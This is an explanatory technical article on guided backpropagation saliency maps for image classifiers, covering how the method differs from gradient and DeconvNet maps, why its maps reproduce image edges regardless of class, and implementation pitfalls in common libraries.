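# Guided backpropagation as a saliency method: image recovery, class insensitivity and clinical explanations

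## What guided backpropagation computes and what it was meant to show

Guided backpropagation is a technique for showing which parts of an image a neural network responded to. A group at the University of Freiburg published it in 2014. It is one of many methods that produce a saliency map, which scores each input pixel by its importance to the model's output. Viewers usually see the scores as a heat map, alone or laid over the original image.

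When a hospital's image classifier labels a chest X-ray "abnormal", the radiologist may ask which pixels led to that label. The classifier's output doesn't show this, because it contains only one number per class. A saliency map is an attempt to identify those pixels afterwards, using the network's weights and the values it computed while processing the scan. Guided backpropagation usually produces a crisp map with recognizable outlines, while the plain derivative produces something closer to scattered dots. Much of the later research examines whether this crispness comes from the image and the method of making the map, and has little to do with the classifier's decision.

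### From pixels to a class score

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks, whose basic component is the filter, a small grid of weights. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies each pixel underneath by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large sum where a bright area on the left borders a dark one, and a sum near zero on an area of uniform brightness. The sums for all positions form a grid called a feature map.

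Each sum then passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into zero. A unit is one position in one feature map, and it is active if its sum was above zero. Many networks add max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps below it, and later layers do the same. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined a network in which second-layer units responded to corners and edges, fourth-layer units to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer units to whole objects. At the top, the network computes a weighted sum for each class, called the logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

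Backpropagation comes from training, where developers need to know how each weight affects the error. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. The backward signal at each unit is the rate at which the output would change if that unit's value rose slightly. A negative signal means that the output would fall. Training changes the weights but not the image, so the calculation normally stops before it reaches the pixels. For a saliency map, it continues to the pixels, as Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) explain in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*.

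### The gradient map

The simplest map of this kind is the gradient map, the true derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear model. If the score of class c for an image I were simply

S_c(I) = wᵀI + b,

then the size of each weight in w would show how much the matching pixel matters for the class. A deep network is far from linear. In the close neighbourhood of one particular image I₀, however, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

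w = ∂S_c/∂I, taken at I₀.

To get one number per pixel, they took the absolute value of the derivative and, for colour images, the largest of the three channel values. The map requires a single backward pass. They used logits rather than probabilities. When describing a related technique, which generates an image typical of a class, they explained that the probability of a class can also rise because the scores of other classes fall.

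The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel measures how much the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. This is narrower than what the radiologist asked. A pixel can have a large derivative even though its current value contributed little to the score, and a pixel with a small derivative can have contributed a lot.

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps quantitatively by turning them into boxes around objects and entering the boxes in the localization part of a 2013 image-recognition contest. The boxes were wrong for 46.4% of test images, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained on object locations. Their fully supervised entry from the year before had an error of 50.0%. So the gradient map carries information about where the object is. But the contest compared the boxes with the object's true position, and a classifier can rely on something other than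 the object.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The literature distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement between a map and what the model used for its output, from plausibility, which is agreement between a map and what a human viewer expects to see marked. Both terms owe much to research on language systems, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep the two separate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model was right.

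Ayyar and colleagues recall a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the presence of snow. A faithful map for that classifier would mark the snow. Most people would accept a map that marked the animal instead, because it looks plausible, and would go on trusting a classifier that fails on huskies photographed in snow. The same could happen with an X-ray if a network relied on a metal marker at the edge of the film. A map that highlighted the lung would look better to the radiologist than one that highlighted the marker, even though the network had relied on the marker.

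People are therefore poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also use a hypothetical system to show that better performance by users is weak evidence of faithfulness. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Although the highlights are random, users would soon do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers.

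They also argue that every explanation loses information because it simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. They would rather ask how faithful a saliency method is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful at all. A single bad example is therefore not enough to reject guided backpropagation, but a systematic reason for its maps to look the same regardless of what the model used to make its prediction would be strong evidence against it.

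The distinction matters in medicine. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a paper on language models, gives clinical decision support as an example of a field that needs faithfulness, since a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it may choose the wrong treatment. This argument is hard to disagree with, though it is not a measurement of harm.

### DeconvNet

Guided backpropagation grew out of a method with a different purpose. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know what the units in the middle of a network respond to. In the first layer a researcher can simply look at the filters, because their weights line up with pixels. Higher up this no longer works. Their solution, the DeconvNet (short for deconvolutional network), runs the network backwards from one chosen unit. They fed an image through the network, set every other value in the chosen unit's layer to zero, and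 then repeated three steps for each layer on the way down:

1. Unpool. Max-pooling throws away all but the largest value in a block, so the forward pass records where each largest value sat. These records are the "switches". The backward pass puts each value back at its recorded place and fills the rest of the block with zeros.
2. Rectify. A ReLU sets all negative values of the backward signal to zero.
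3. Filter. The same learned filters, flipped horizontally and vertically, spread each value over the area below.

They justified the backward ReLU, the step that replaces negative backward signals with zero, by arguing that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU in the forward pass, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map should not be negative either. This makes sense if the backward signal is a reconstruction of the network's values, but less sense if it is a rate of change, which can be negative. All the later difficulty with the backward ReLU starts from this ambiguity.

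Zeiler and Fergus claimed that the resulting pictures implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, meaning useful for telling classes apart. When visualizations of an earlier network showed artefacts in its second layer, they shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them in steps of two pixels instead of four, which improved accuracy. They also slid a grey square over test images. When the square covered the structure that appeared in a unit's picture, the activity of that feature map dropped sharply, which is evidence that the picture shows what the feature map responds to.

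This evidence does not show that the picture explains the class decision. In one of the paper's own examples, a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the grey square lowered the score of the correct class most when it covered the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to human faces, but the classifier's answer depended on the dog. A classifier combines many feature maps, so a picture of what excites one of them gives little information about their combined effect.

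Weeks later, Simonyan and colleagues compared the DeconvNet with the gradient step by step. Both procedures use switches to put values back at max-pooling layers and apply the flipped filters at convolutions. They differ only at the ReLU.

### The guided rule

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper mainly about whether image classifiers need max-pooling. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their best network without pooling had an error of 9.08%, against 9.74% for the pooled network they derived it from. They then used the DeconvNet to see what a network of this kind had learned. But without pooling there are no switches for the DeconvNet to use, and it failed to produce any recognizable structure for the higher layers.

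*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) explains that the DeconvNet's ReLU step depends on the sign of the backward signal, not on which units the image activated. Without the switches, the backward pass contains nothing specific to the image, so it produces the same output for every image, a kind of average of the patterns that excite the unit.

Springenberg and colleagues addressed this by restoring information from the forward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at units that were inactive in the forward pass, and the DeconvNet blocks it where it is negative. Their method does both. They called it guided backpropagation because, on their account, the signal from the higher layers adds guidance to the usual procedure. They blocked negative signals because these belong to units that lower the value of the target unit, and they wanted to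 show what raises it.

They claimed that the method "produces sharper visualizations of descriptive image regions" than earlier techniques and works without switches. To compare the methods fairly, they added max-pooling to a twelve-layer network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, so that the DeconvNet would have its switches. They then printed the pictures from plain backpropagation, the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation side by side. Because adding pooling after training might have put the DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network that had used max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation gave the cleaner pictures there too.

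The paper made this comparison by eye, with no score for the quality of a map and no check that changing the marked pixels changes the output. This was normal at the time. As late as 2018, the survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* listed as a major limitation of visualization research that interpretation typically rests on visual inspection by a method's inventors. In the terms above, the original evidence for guided backpropagation concerned plausibility, though its inventors mostly wanted pictures of what units respond to and had not set out to explain a diagnosis to a doctor.

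Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) note in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet had drawn a lot of attention inside and outside machine learning, but that how their maps relate to the network's decisions had remained largely unexplored. Tutorials show why people find the maps persuasive. An example from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, recommends the guided map of a poodle because it brings out the eyes and nose more clearly. A programming blog post, Coders Kitchen's *Guided Backpropagation with PyTorch and TensorFlow*, says that a guided map of a lion clearly shows what the network was focusing on and that this agrees with intuition. People look at eyes, noses and lions' heads, but neither page tests whether the classifier depended on them.

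### Three rules for one step

All three methods use the same backward pass and differ only in the rule they apply at each ReLU. Let y be the input to the ReLU on the forward pass, R the backward signal arriving from the layer above, and T the signal passed to the layer below.

| Method | Value of T |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | R if y > 0, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

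The gradient passes a signal where the unit was active, the DeconvNet passes it where the signal is positive, and guided backpropagation passes it only where both conditions hold. Nie and colleagues point out that the three maps would be the same in a network without ReLUs. The linear model that motivated the gradient map therefore cannot explain why guided maps look so different.

The guided map is generally not the derivative of the model's score. A derivative adds up a pixel's positive and negative influences on the score along every path through the network. Guided backpropagation discards the signal at any unit where the sum is negative, and it repeats this at every layer on the way down. The values in the finished map therefore no longer predict how the logit changes when a pixel changes. Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient in a figure caption.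 The guided map and the gradient map coincide if no active unit receives a negative signal, but this is very unlikely in a deep network with weights of both signs.

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives a simpler explanation of a variant of the method, in which a pixel shows up only if some path connects it to the output through active units, with a positive derivative at every step. This explanation is helpful, but it needs two corrections for the standard rule. First, a unit needs such a path to the output to receive a signal, but the path is not sufficient, because stronger negative influences may reach the unit by other paths and cancel the signal. Second, there is no ReLU between the first filters and the pixels, so the last step can still produce negative values in the map.

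### A three-pixel network

A network small enough to compute by hand shows the differences. The image has three pixels with values (3, 2, 1), getting darker from left to right. Each of four filters takes all three pixels as input and is followed by a ReLU. The scores for two classes, A and B, are weighted sums of the four ReLU outputs.

| Filter | Weights on the pixels | Sum | After the ReLU | Weight in class A | Weight in class B |
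|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Filters 1 and 2 compare neighbouring pixels. Filter 3 copies the third pixel. Filter 4 gives −3, so its ReLU turns it off.

The logit of class A is 1·1 + 1·1 − 3·1 + 1·0 = −1. The logit of class B is 2·1 + 2·1 − 0.5·1 + 1·0 = 3.5, so the network predicts B. Filter 3 makes A's logit negative because its weight for A is −3.

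In the backward pass, the signal that reaches each ReLU is the class's weight for that filter. Each rule determines which signals pass through, and the map is the sum of the filters, each multiplied by the signal that passes through its ReLU.

The gradient keeps filters 1, 2 and 3, because they were active:

- Class A: 1·(1, −1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, −1) − 3·(0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, −4)
- Class B: 2·(1, −1, 0) + 2·(0, 1, −1) − 0.5·(0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, −2.5)

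The DeconvNet keeps filters 1, 2 and 4, because their signals are positive. It thereby includes filter 4, which played no part in processing this image:

- Class A: 1·(1, −1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, −1) + 1·(−1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, −1)
- Class B: 2·(1, −1, 0) + 2·(0, 1, −1) + 1·(−1, 0, 0) = (1, 0, −2)

Guided backpropagation keeps only filters 1 and 2:

- Class A: 1·(1, −1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, −1) = (1, 0, −1)
- Class B: 2·(1, −1, 0) + 2·(0, 1, −1) = (2, 0, −2)

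Software normally rescales a map before showing it, so that the largest value gets the strongest colour. After rescaling, the two guided maps are identical. The gradient maps still differ, because the third pixel counts four times as much as the first for class A but only 1.25 times as much for class B. A viewer of the guided maps would conclude that the network uses the same evidence in the same proportions for both classes, and would learn nothing about the filter that lowers the score for class A.

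The pattern (1, 0, −1) is also one of the simplest edge filters in image processing, since it subtracts the right-hand pixel from the left-hand one. In a full-sized network, the active filters at thousands of positions add up in a similar way, and the sum tends to resemble the input image. This effect is known as image recovery.

The guided map is not a derivative here, as a small change to the input shows. If the third pixel rises from 1 to 1.1, filter 2 gives 0.9 and filter 3 gives 1.1, so the logit of class A becomes 1 + 0.9 − 3.3 = −1.4. This is a fall of 0.4, which matches the gradient of −4. The guided value of −1 would imply a fall of 0.1, which would be correct for a network without filter 3.

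The DeconvNet's map depends on the image only through the pooling switches. This network has no pooling, so the map for class A would be (0, 0, −1) for any image.

This example is not evidence about real networks. Its weights were chosen to show the mechanism, and small changes to them undo the effect. The guided maps coincide because each class gives filters 1 and 2 the same weight, and because the guided rule removes filters 3 and 4, on which the classes differ in proportion. Filter 3 is removed because its signal is negative for both classes, and filter 4 because it was inactive. If class B had weights 2 and 1 on the first two filters, its guided map would be (2, −1, −1), which is clearly different from the map for class A. Whether large trained networks behave like the original example or this modified one is an empirical question.

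### Where the rule does not fit the network

Xplique's toolkit page and the other published definitions of guided backpropagation all give a formula that includes the ReLU. Many newer image networks use smoother functions, such as GELU or Swish, which let small negative values through. A ReLU is clearly either active or inactive, and its derivative is either one or zero. The derivative of GELU or Swish takes intermediate values and is negative for some inputs. To apply guided backpropagation to these functions, a programmer could block the signal wherever the input was below zero, or keep the function's own derivative and only remove negative signals afterwards. These choices give different maps, and there is no standard version.

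An implementation of guided backpropagation can also miss some of a network's ReLUs. In PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, a developer can write a ReLU as a module, which is a named component of the network, or as a bare function call. Developers usually implement the guided rule with hooks, small pieces of code that alter the backward signal as it passes through a module. These hooks do not reach function calls, as a PyTorch forum user described in *How to register hook function for functional form?*. At a missed ReLU, the ordinary derivative applies and negative signals get through. In some code for DenseNet, a common architecture in medical imaging, most ReLUs are modules but the last is a function call, so the guided rule would apply everywhere except at the last ReLU.

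The documentation for Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, warns about this. Captum's code attaches hooks only to components of PyTorch's own ReLU type. If a network has none, the code as written raises no error and returns the plain gradient under the name of guided backpropagation. The only on-screen message refers to hooks on ReLU activations, and it appears whether or not the code finds any. The TensorFlow framework has a similar problem. Coders Kitchen mentions that TensorFlow contains several versions of ReLU and that the tutorial's code replaces only one.

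MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, instead looks for components with "relu" in their name and temporarily replaces them with a ReLU that follows the guided rule. But MONAI's DenseNet names an activation component "relu2" whatever function the developer has chosen for it. Judging from the code, a DenseNet with a different activation function would have it replaced by a ReLU while the map is being computed. The map would then come from a network that differs from the trained one, and whose logits may differ from those the clinician saw.

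The forum thread *GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet* shows how hard such faults are to notice. A user with photographs of skin cancer applied Captum's Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided map by a coarser map of the relevant region, to a network that uses Swish and contains no ReLU modules. The resulting image showed almost nothing. The user suspected the activation function and replaced every Swish with a ReLU, which produced a black square, then retrained the network with ReLUs and got much the same result. At least part of the problem was scaling, because the map's values ran from about −0.39 to 0.27 and the plotting code was meant for values between 0 and 1. With the scaling corrected, an image appeared, but the user still found it not very informative. The software gave no warning that the guided rule had nothing to act on in the original network. A developer can check for this by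 comparing the guided map with the plain gradient for the same image and class. If the two are equal to the last digit, the rule was almost certainly never applied. Detecting partial failures requires comparing the number of ReLUs in the network with the number of hooks.

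## Why the maps redraw the image and its edges

The hand-picked weights of the three-pixel network turned its guided maps into an edge filter. Nie and colleagues instead studied networks whose weights are all random. A random network has learned nothing about any class, so if its guided map still looks like the photograph, the resemblance must come from the image, the network's layout and the backward rule. They proved that guided maps do resemble the image in a random network with one convolutional layer. For trained networks, their argument relies on approximations and on inspecting one well-known classifier.

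### A network with random weights

The network has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a weighted sum for each class. (The paper also counts the input and the output, and so speaks of three layers.) The image is a list x of pixel values, scaled so that their squares add up to one. The layer has N filters with p weights each, and it applies every filter to many small patches of the image. If w_i stands for filter i and y_j for patch j, the logit of class k is

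f_k(x) = Σ_j Σ_i V_ijk · max(0, w_i · y_j),

where V_ijk is the weight that class k gives to filter i at patch j. Every V and every entry of every filter is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

In the backward pass, each filter adds a copy of itself to the map at the position of the patch, multiplied by the signal that gets through its ReLU. The guided map of class k is therefore

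s_k(x) = (1/Z) · Σ_j Σ_i max(0, V_ijk) · [w_i · y_j > 0] · w_i.

The square bracket equals 1 if filter i is active on patch j and 0 otherwise, and Z rescales the result for display. The gradient map uses V_ijk instead of max(0, V_ijk). The DeconvNet keeps max(0, V_ijk) but omits the bracket.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that, if N is sufficiently large,

s_k(x) ≈ x.

The class k does not appear on the right-hand side, so guided backpropagation returns the photograph whichever class the user chooses. If the map displayed the network's weights, as the linear model suggests, it would be noise.

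### Why the active filters add up to the patch

A patch y and a filter w are both lists of p numbers, so they can be pictured as arrows in a space with p dimensions. A filter is active if w · y is above zero, which means that the angle between the two arrows is less than 90°. When the active filters are averaged, their parts perpendicular to y cancel because the normal distribution has no preferred direction, while their parts along y remain because they are all positive.

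The part of a random filter along y is itself normally distributed with standard deviation c. If zeros replace the negative values of such a variable, its average is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. This gives

average of w · [w · y > 0] = c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The average runs over all filters and counts the inactive ones as zero. Among the active half alone it is twice as large.

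The backward pass multiplies each filter by its signal. After the backward ReLU that signal is max(0, V), which is never negative and also averages c/√(2π). Since the class weights are independent of the filters, the two averages multiply, and the N filters together contribute roughly

N · c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖

at each patch. Another class has other values of V, but after the backward ReLU they have the same average, so the sum points in the same direction.

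The gradient map does not recover the image because its signals are the raw values of V, half of them positive and half negative. About half of the active filters therefore enter with a minus sign, and the contributions cancel on average, leaving a random remainder. The DeconvNet's signals are non-negative, but it also fails because it includes the inactive filters, so its filters point in all directions and average to zero. Both maps approach Gaussian noise as N grows, according to Theorem 2 of the paper. Image recovery in this network needs both the forward and the backward condition.

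The proof of Theorem 2 contains a harmless error. In the paper's appendix, the variance of the gradient map includes a small term with information about the image, "buried" in the noise. This term arises because the formula spreads the inactive filters over the plane perpendicular to the patch, when they contribute zero. Setting their contribution to zero removes the term, and the variance then doesn't depend on the image.

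### From patches back to the whole image

Dividing a patch y by its norm ‖y‖ keeps the pattern within the patch but discards its strength. The patches (3, 2, 1) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) both become (0.80, 0.53, 0.27). Adding up the overlapping normalized patches multiplies each pixel of the image by the sum of 1/‖y‖ over all the patches that contain it. This factor is larger in dim areas than in bright ones.

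To get from here to "≈ x", Nie and colleagues assume in their appendix, as an idealization, that all patches have the same length, and they ignore the borders of the image. The theorem in the main text omits the equal-length assumption and requires only many filters. Patches in photographs differ in length, and more filters would not help, since the factor 1/‖y‖ is a property of the image.

A row of pixels shows how much this can matter. Let the pixels have the value 1 on the left and 2 on the right, and let each patch cover three neighbours. With infinitely many random filters, the map near the step would be, up to a common factor:

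| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Map | 1.73 | 1.56 | 1.32 | 2.06 | 1.82 | 1.73 |

The map has the same value on both sides away from the step, although one side of the image is twice as bright. It marks only the step, with a dip on the dark side and a peak on the bright side. So the exact limit is closer to a picture with evened-out brightness and strengthened edges than to the original. If the classifier first subtracts an average colour from the image, as many do, areas above and below the average keep opposite signs, but their distance from the average is lost. The theorem's main point still holds, because the map contains no information about the class.

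### Why small filters matter

With a finite number of filters, the sideways parts don't cancel completely. Nie and colleagues cite a general bound under which the number of filters needed for an error ε grows as p/ε², apart from some smaller factors. For filters of 3×3 pixels in three colours, p is 27, and they conclude that on the order of a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. (If c is 1, the average has a length of 0.4, so the error is up to a quarter of that length.) A fully connected unit takes in every pixel, so for a colour image of 224×224 pixels p is 150,528, and the same formula gives about 15 million units. The paper therefore names local connections as the second cause of crisp maps, alongside the backward ReLU.

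A rough calculation that is not in the paper makes the comparison more concrete. For a single patch, the signal is the sum found above, with a length of N · c²/(2π). The noise is the random remainder. Each of the p entries of one filter's contribution has a mean square of about c²/2 · c²/2 = c⁴/4, so the remainder from N filters has a typical length of √(Np) · c²/2. Dividing one by the other gives

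signal/noise ≈ (1/π) · √(N/p).

The paper's experiments used a photograph of a tabby cat and networks with random weights that had a standard deviation of 0.1. The convolutional network had 256 filters of 7×7 pixels in three colours, which moved across the image in steps of two pixels. The fully connected network had 4,096 hidden units. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat in the convolutional network but noise in the fully connected one. The gradient map and the DeconvNet gave noise in both. The estimate fits this result, with a ratio of 0.42 for the convolutional network and 0.05 for the fully connected one.

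Nie and colleagues then varied the number of filters in the convolutional network and hidden units in the fully connected one. To save computation, they shrank the image for the fully connected network to 64×64 pixels. Both networks produced better pictures with more filters or units. But even with 70,000 hidden units, a number they call "definitely unrealistic", the fully connected network did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

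| Random network | N | p | Estimated ratio for one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 7×7×3 filters | 64 | 147 | 0.21 |
| Convolutional, 7×7×3 filters | 256 | 147 | 0.42 |
| Fully connected, 224×224×3 image | 4,096 | 150,528 | 0.05 |
| Fully connected, 64×64×3 image | 70,000 | 12,288 | 0.76 |

Here the estimate ranks the networks in the wrong order because it covers a single patch and omits the averaging over overlapping patches. With 7-pixel filters and steps of two, a pixel away from the border lies in 9, 12 or 16 patches, whose random errors partly cancel. A fully connected network has only one "patch", the whole image, so it has no overlapping patches to average. The formula explains why a few thousand fully connected units are far too few to recover a large photograph, but it can't rank networks of different kinds.

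### Pooling and depth

Real classifiers have more than one layer and often use max-pooling, which matters most for the DeconvNet. After a ReLU no value is negative, so the largest value in a block belongs to an active unit, except in the rare case that every unit in the block is inactive. The switches send the backward signal only to the units that pooling picked, which keeps nearly all inactive filters out of the DeconvNet's map. The DeconvNet therefore behaves almost like guided backpropagation.

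Nie and colleagues tested this by adding one max-pooling layer to their random convolutional network. The DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognizable picture, while the other two maps hardly changed. The DeconvNet map still doesn't match the guided backpropagation map exactly, because pooling also skips some active units. They suggest that this difference may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

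For deeper random networks, the paper's Proposition 1 states that the signals propagated back to the first layer are approximately independent and normally distributed around zero, like the class weights V in the small network. If so, the backward ReLU at the first layer has the same effect as before, and depth changes little.

This proposition is hard to reconcile with Theorem 1. The proposition's proof neglects each unit's influence on whether the units above it are active. That influence is tiny for each pair of units, but it makes active filters tend to align with their input, and it adds up over many filters. Applied to a higher layer, the reasoning behind Theorem 1 implies that the backward signal should resemble the layer's input. That input has passed through a ReLU and is never negative, so the signal would not be centred on zero. Both arguments lead to image recovery at the bottom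 of the network, but the proposition neglects a resemblance that would probably improve the recovery.

The experiment is easier to trust than the proof. VGG-16, a 2014 classifier that appears in much of this research, has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. When all its weights were random, its guided and DeconvNet maps still reproduced the cat in fine detail, while its gradient map was noise. ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip over layers, behaved similarly but added a grid-like texture. The paper conjectures that the skip connections cause this texture.

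### From random to trained weights

Trained filters do not point in all directions, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them. For these filters, Nie and colleagues use a two-step argument instead.

Trained filters fill only a small part of the space of possible patches, leaving what the paper calls "dead zones". A patch in a dead zone makes an angle of more than 90° with every filter, so it activates none of them and leaves no trace in the map. The first-layer filters of a trained network typically look like small striped patterns and respond to edges, so patches without edges probably drop out there. Later layers remove other kinds of patches, and what remains forms a filtered version of the photograph.

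The second step explains why this filtered image should be the same for every class. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers feed a fully connected layer of 4,096 units. For two of these units, picked at random, the paper plots the distribution of their incoming weights, and the two histograms look very much alike. Nie and colleagues infer that the guided map of any unit in this layer is nearly the same picture, which they call F_conv(x). The guided map of a class is a weighted sum of these pictures, and the backward ReLU makes the weights non-negative. Adding up copies of one picture with non-negative weights gives the same picture again, only brighter or darker, and the rescaling for display removes the difference. Hence

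s_k(x) ≈ F_conv(x) for every class k.

If the weights had both signs, as they do in the gradient, a picture common to the units would largely cancel, and the small differences between the units would become visible. These differences could contain information about the class.

The inference from the histograms is the weakest step in the argument. Similar histograms show that two units have a similar mix of large and small weights, but not that they give the same weight to the same input. Shuffling a unit's weights would leave its histogram unchanged but make it respond to something else. For the argument to work, something further down must also blend the pictures together, and the paper does not prove that this happens. The paper's tests support the conclusion better than this argument does. In those tests, the guided maps barely changed with a different class or with random weights in the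 fully connected layers.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey by Sarpong and Commey, separates theorems about a method, which hold for any dataset or architecture, from hypotheses about particular datasets or architectures. By this standard, image recovery in trained networks is still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. The proof covers the direction of each patch in one layer of random filters. Equal patch lengths are an idealization, independence between layers is an approximation, and the common picture F_conv(x) is generalized from one trained network.

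Other experiments on a trained VGG-16 support the role of the backward ReLU. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, compared methods that pass only positive signals backwards with versions that also let negative signals through. This comparison adds little for guided backpropagation, which is just the gradient without the backward ReLU. But in two other methods, the version with both signs responded to random weights, while the positive-only version hardly did. They also changed Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients for one class, so that it added up only positive quantities. Its maps then turned into silhouettes of the objects in the image, and in earlier layers into edges. This suggests that adding only positive quantities causes the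 problem in any method that does it.

### How one filter produces edges

The dead-zone argument doesn't fully explain why uniform areas look blank. An edge filter's sum on a uniform patch is near zero but can be slightly positive, and the forward ReLU passes the full signal for any positive sum. Some edge filters should therefore be active in uniform areas.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, analysed a case that helps to fill this gap. Their network applies a single 3×3 filter to a grey-scale image, followed by a ReLU, and its output is the sum of all the resulting values. The derivative at a pixel is then

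Σ (filter weight × 1 if the unit at that position is active, otherwise 0),

with the sum running over the nine filter positions that include the pixel. Nothing else about the image enters the formula. The pattern of active and inactive units around the pixel fully determines its value in the map. Nine units have 512 possible patterns, so the map can contain at most 512 different values.

In a uniform area, all nine units are in the same state, and every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, some units switch on or off, which changes the map. For example, a filter with the weights (1, −3, 1) can be applied to a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. On equal pixels the filter gives a negative sum, so it is inactive. It is active only when centred on the last 1, where the sum is 1 − 3 + 5 = 3. The resulting map is (0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0), which is zero except near the edge.

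An edge filter leaves uniform areas nearly blank even if it is active there. The value in such an area is then the sum of all the filter's weights, and the positive and negative weights roughly cancel. This reasoning is exact only if all positions receive the same backward signal, as they do in this small network.

They all receive a signal of +1, so the backward ReLU removes nothing and the guided map is identical to the gradient map. Edges can therefore appear without training and without the backward ReLU. In a larger network, the backward ReLU stops the edge patterns of many filters from combining with random signs and turning into noise. Adebayo and colleagues say only that their analysis "perhaps" extends to several layers.

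They also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. For a trained Inception v3 classifier, the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled the edge detector's output more than those from the other methods did. Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison on three photographs, using a detector that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The guided maps of a trained VGG-16 looked much the same as this detector's output at first, but closer inspection showed that they lacked some of the background the detector had kept. So training does affect the guided map, through the patterns that the convolutional filters pass on.

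### A weaker assumption about the weights

The derivation of Theorem 1 used the normal distribution mainly for its symmetry. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) requires only that the weights have mean zero and are isotropic, meaning that a filter is equally likely to point in any direction. The filter's length may follow any distribution. The sideways parts still cancel, and the map of a network with one hidden layer still approaches the image as the number of filters grows. The paper measures the resemblance by the cosine of the angle between map and image, which is 1 if the two are identical up to brightness.

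Their result covers every method that follows what they call a "negative filtering rule". Such a method sets some terms of the ordinary backward pass to zero and thereby increases the inner product of the backward signal with the values that entered the layer, which is the sum of signal × activation over the layer's units. Guided backpropagation qualifies because it sets negative signals to zero. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so each unit with a negative signal lowers the sum, and removing such units can only raise it.

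The three-pixel network, with its image (3, 2, 1), illustrates the definition. For class A, the gradient map is (1, 0, −4), and its inner product with the image is 3 − 4 = −1. This equals the logit of class A, as it must in a ReLU network without constant terms. The guided map (1, 0, −1) gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is the sum of the positive contributions to the logit. It resembles the image more than the gradient map does because it leaves out the negative contributions.

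A larger inner product doesn't guarantee a closer resemblance, because it also grows when the map has larger values. Suppose an image has two pixels, (1, 0), and two active filters, (1, 10) and (0.1, 10), receive signals of +1 and −1. The gradient map is (0.9, 0), which matches the image except in brightness. The guided map is (1, 10), which barely resembles it. Over many filters, such cases cancel out if the weights are isotropic, but not necessarily if they are trained.

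The class also includes RectGrad, which keeps a signal only where signal × activation exceeds a threshold. It also includes a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score down in proportion to positive contributions, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which uses the same rule in most layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) had earlier given a different explanation for these last two. It showed that their rule multiplies many matrices without negative entries, and that under mild conditions the product converges to a matrix that sends every input in the same direction. The top layers can then change only the overall scale of the map. The theorem does not extend to guided backpropagation, because its backward ReLU is not a matrix multiplication. Sixt and colleagues describe guided backpropagation's failure as a different one and refer to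 the analysis by Nie and colleagues, who had corrected an error that Sixt found in it.

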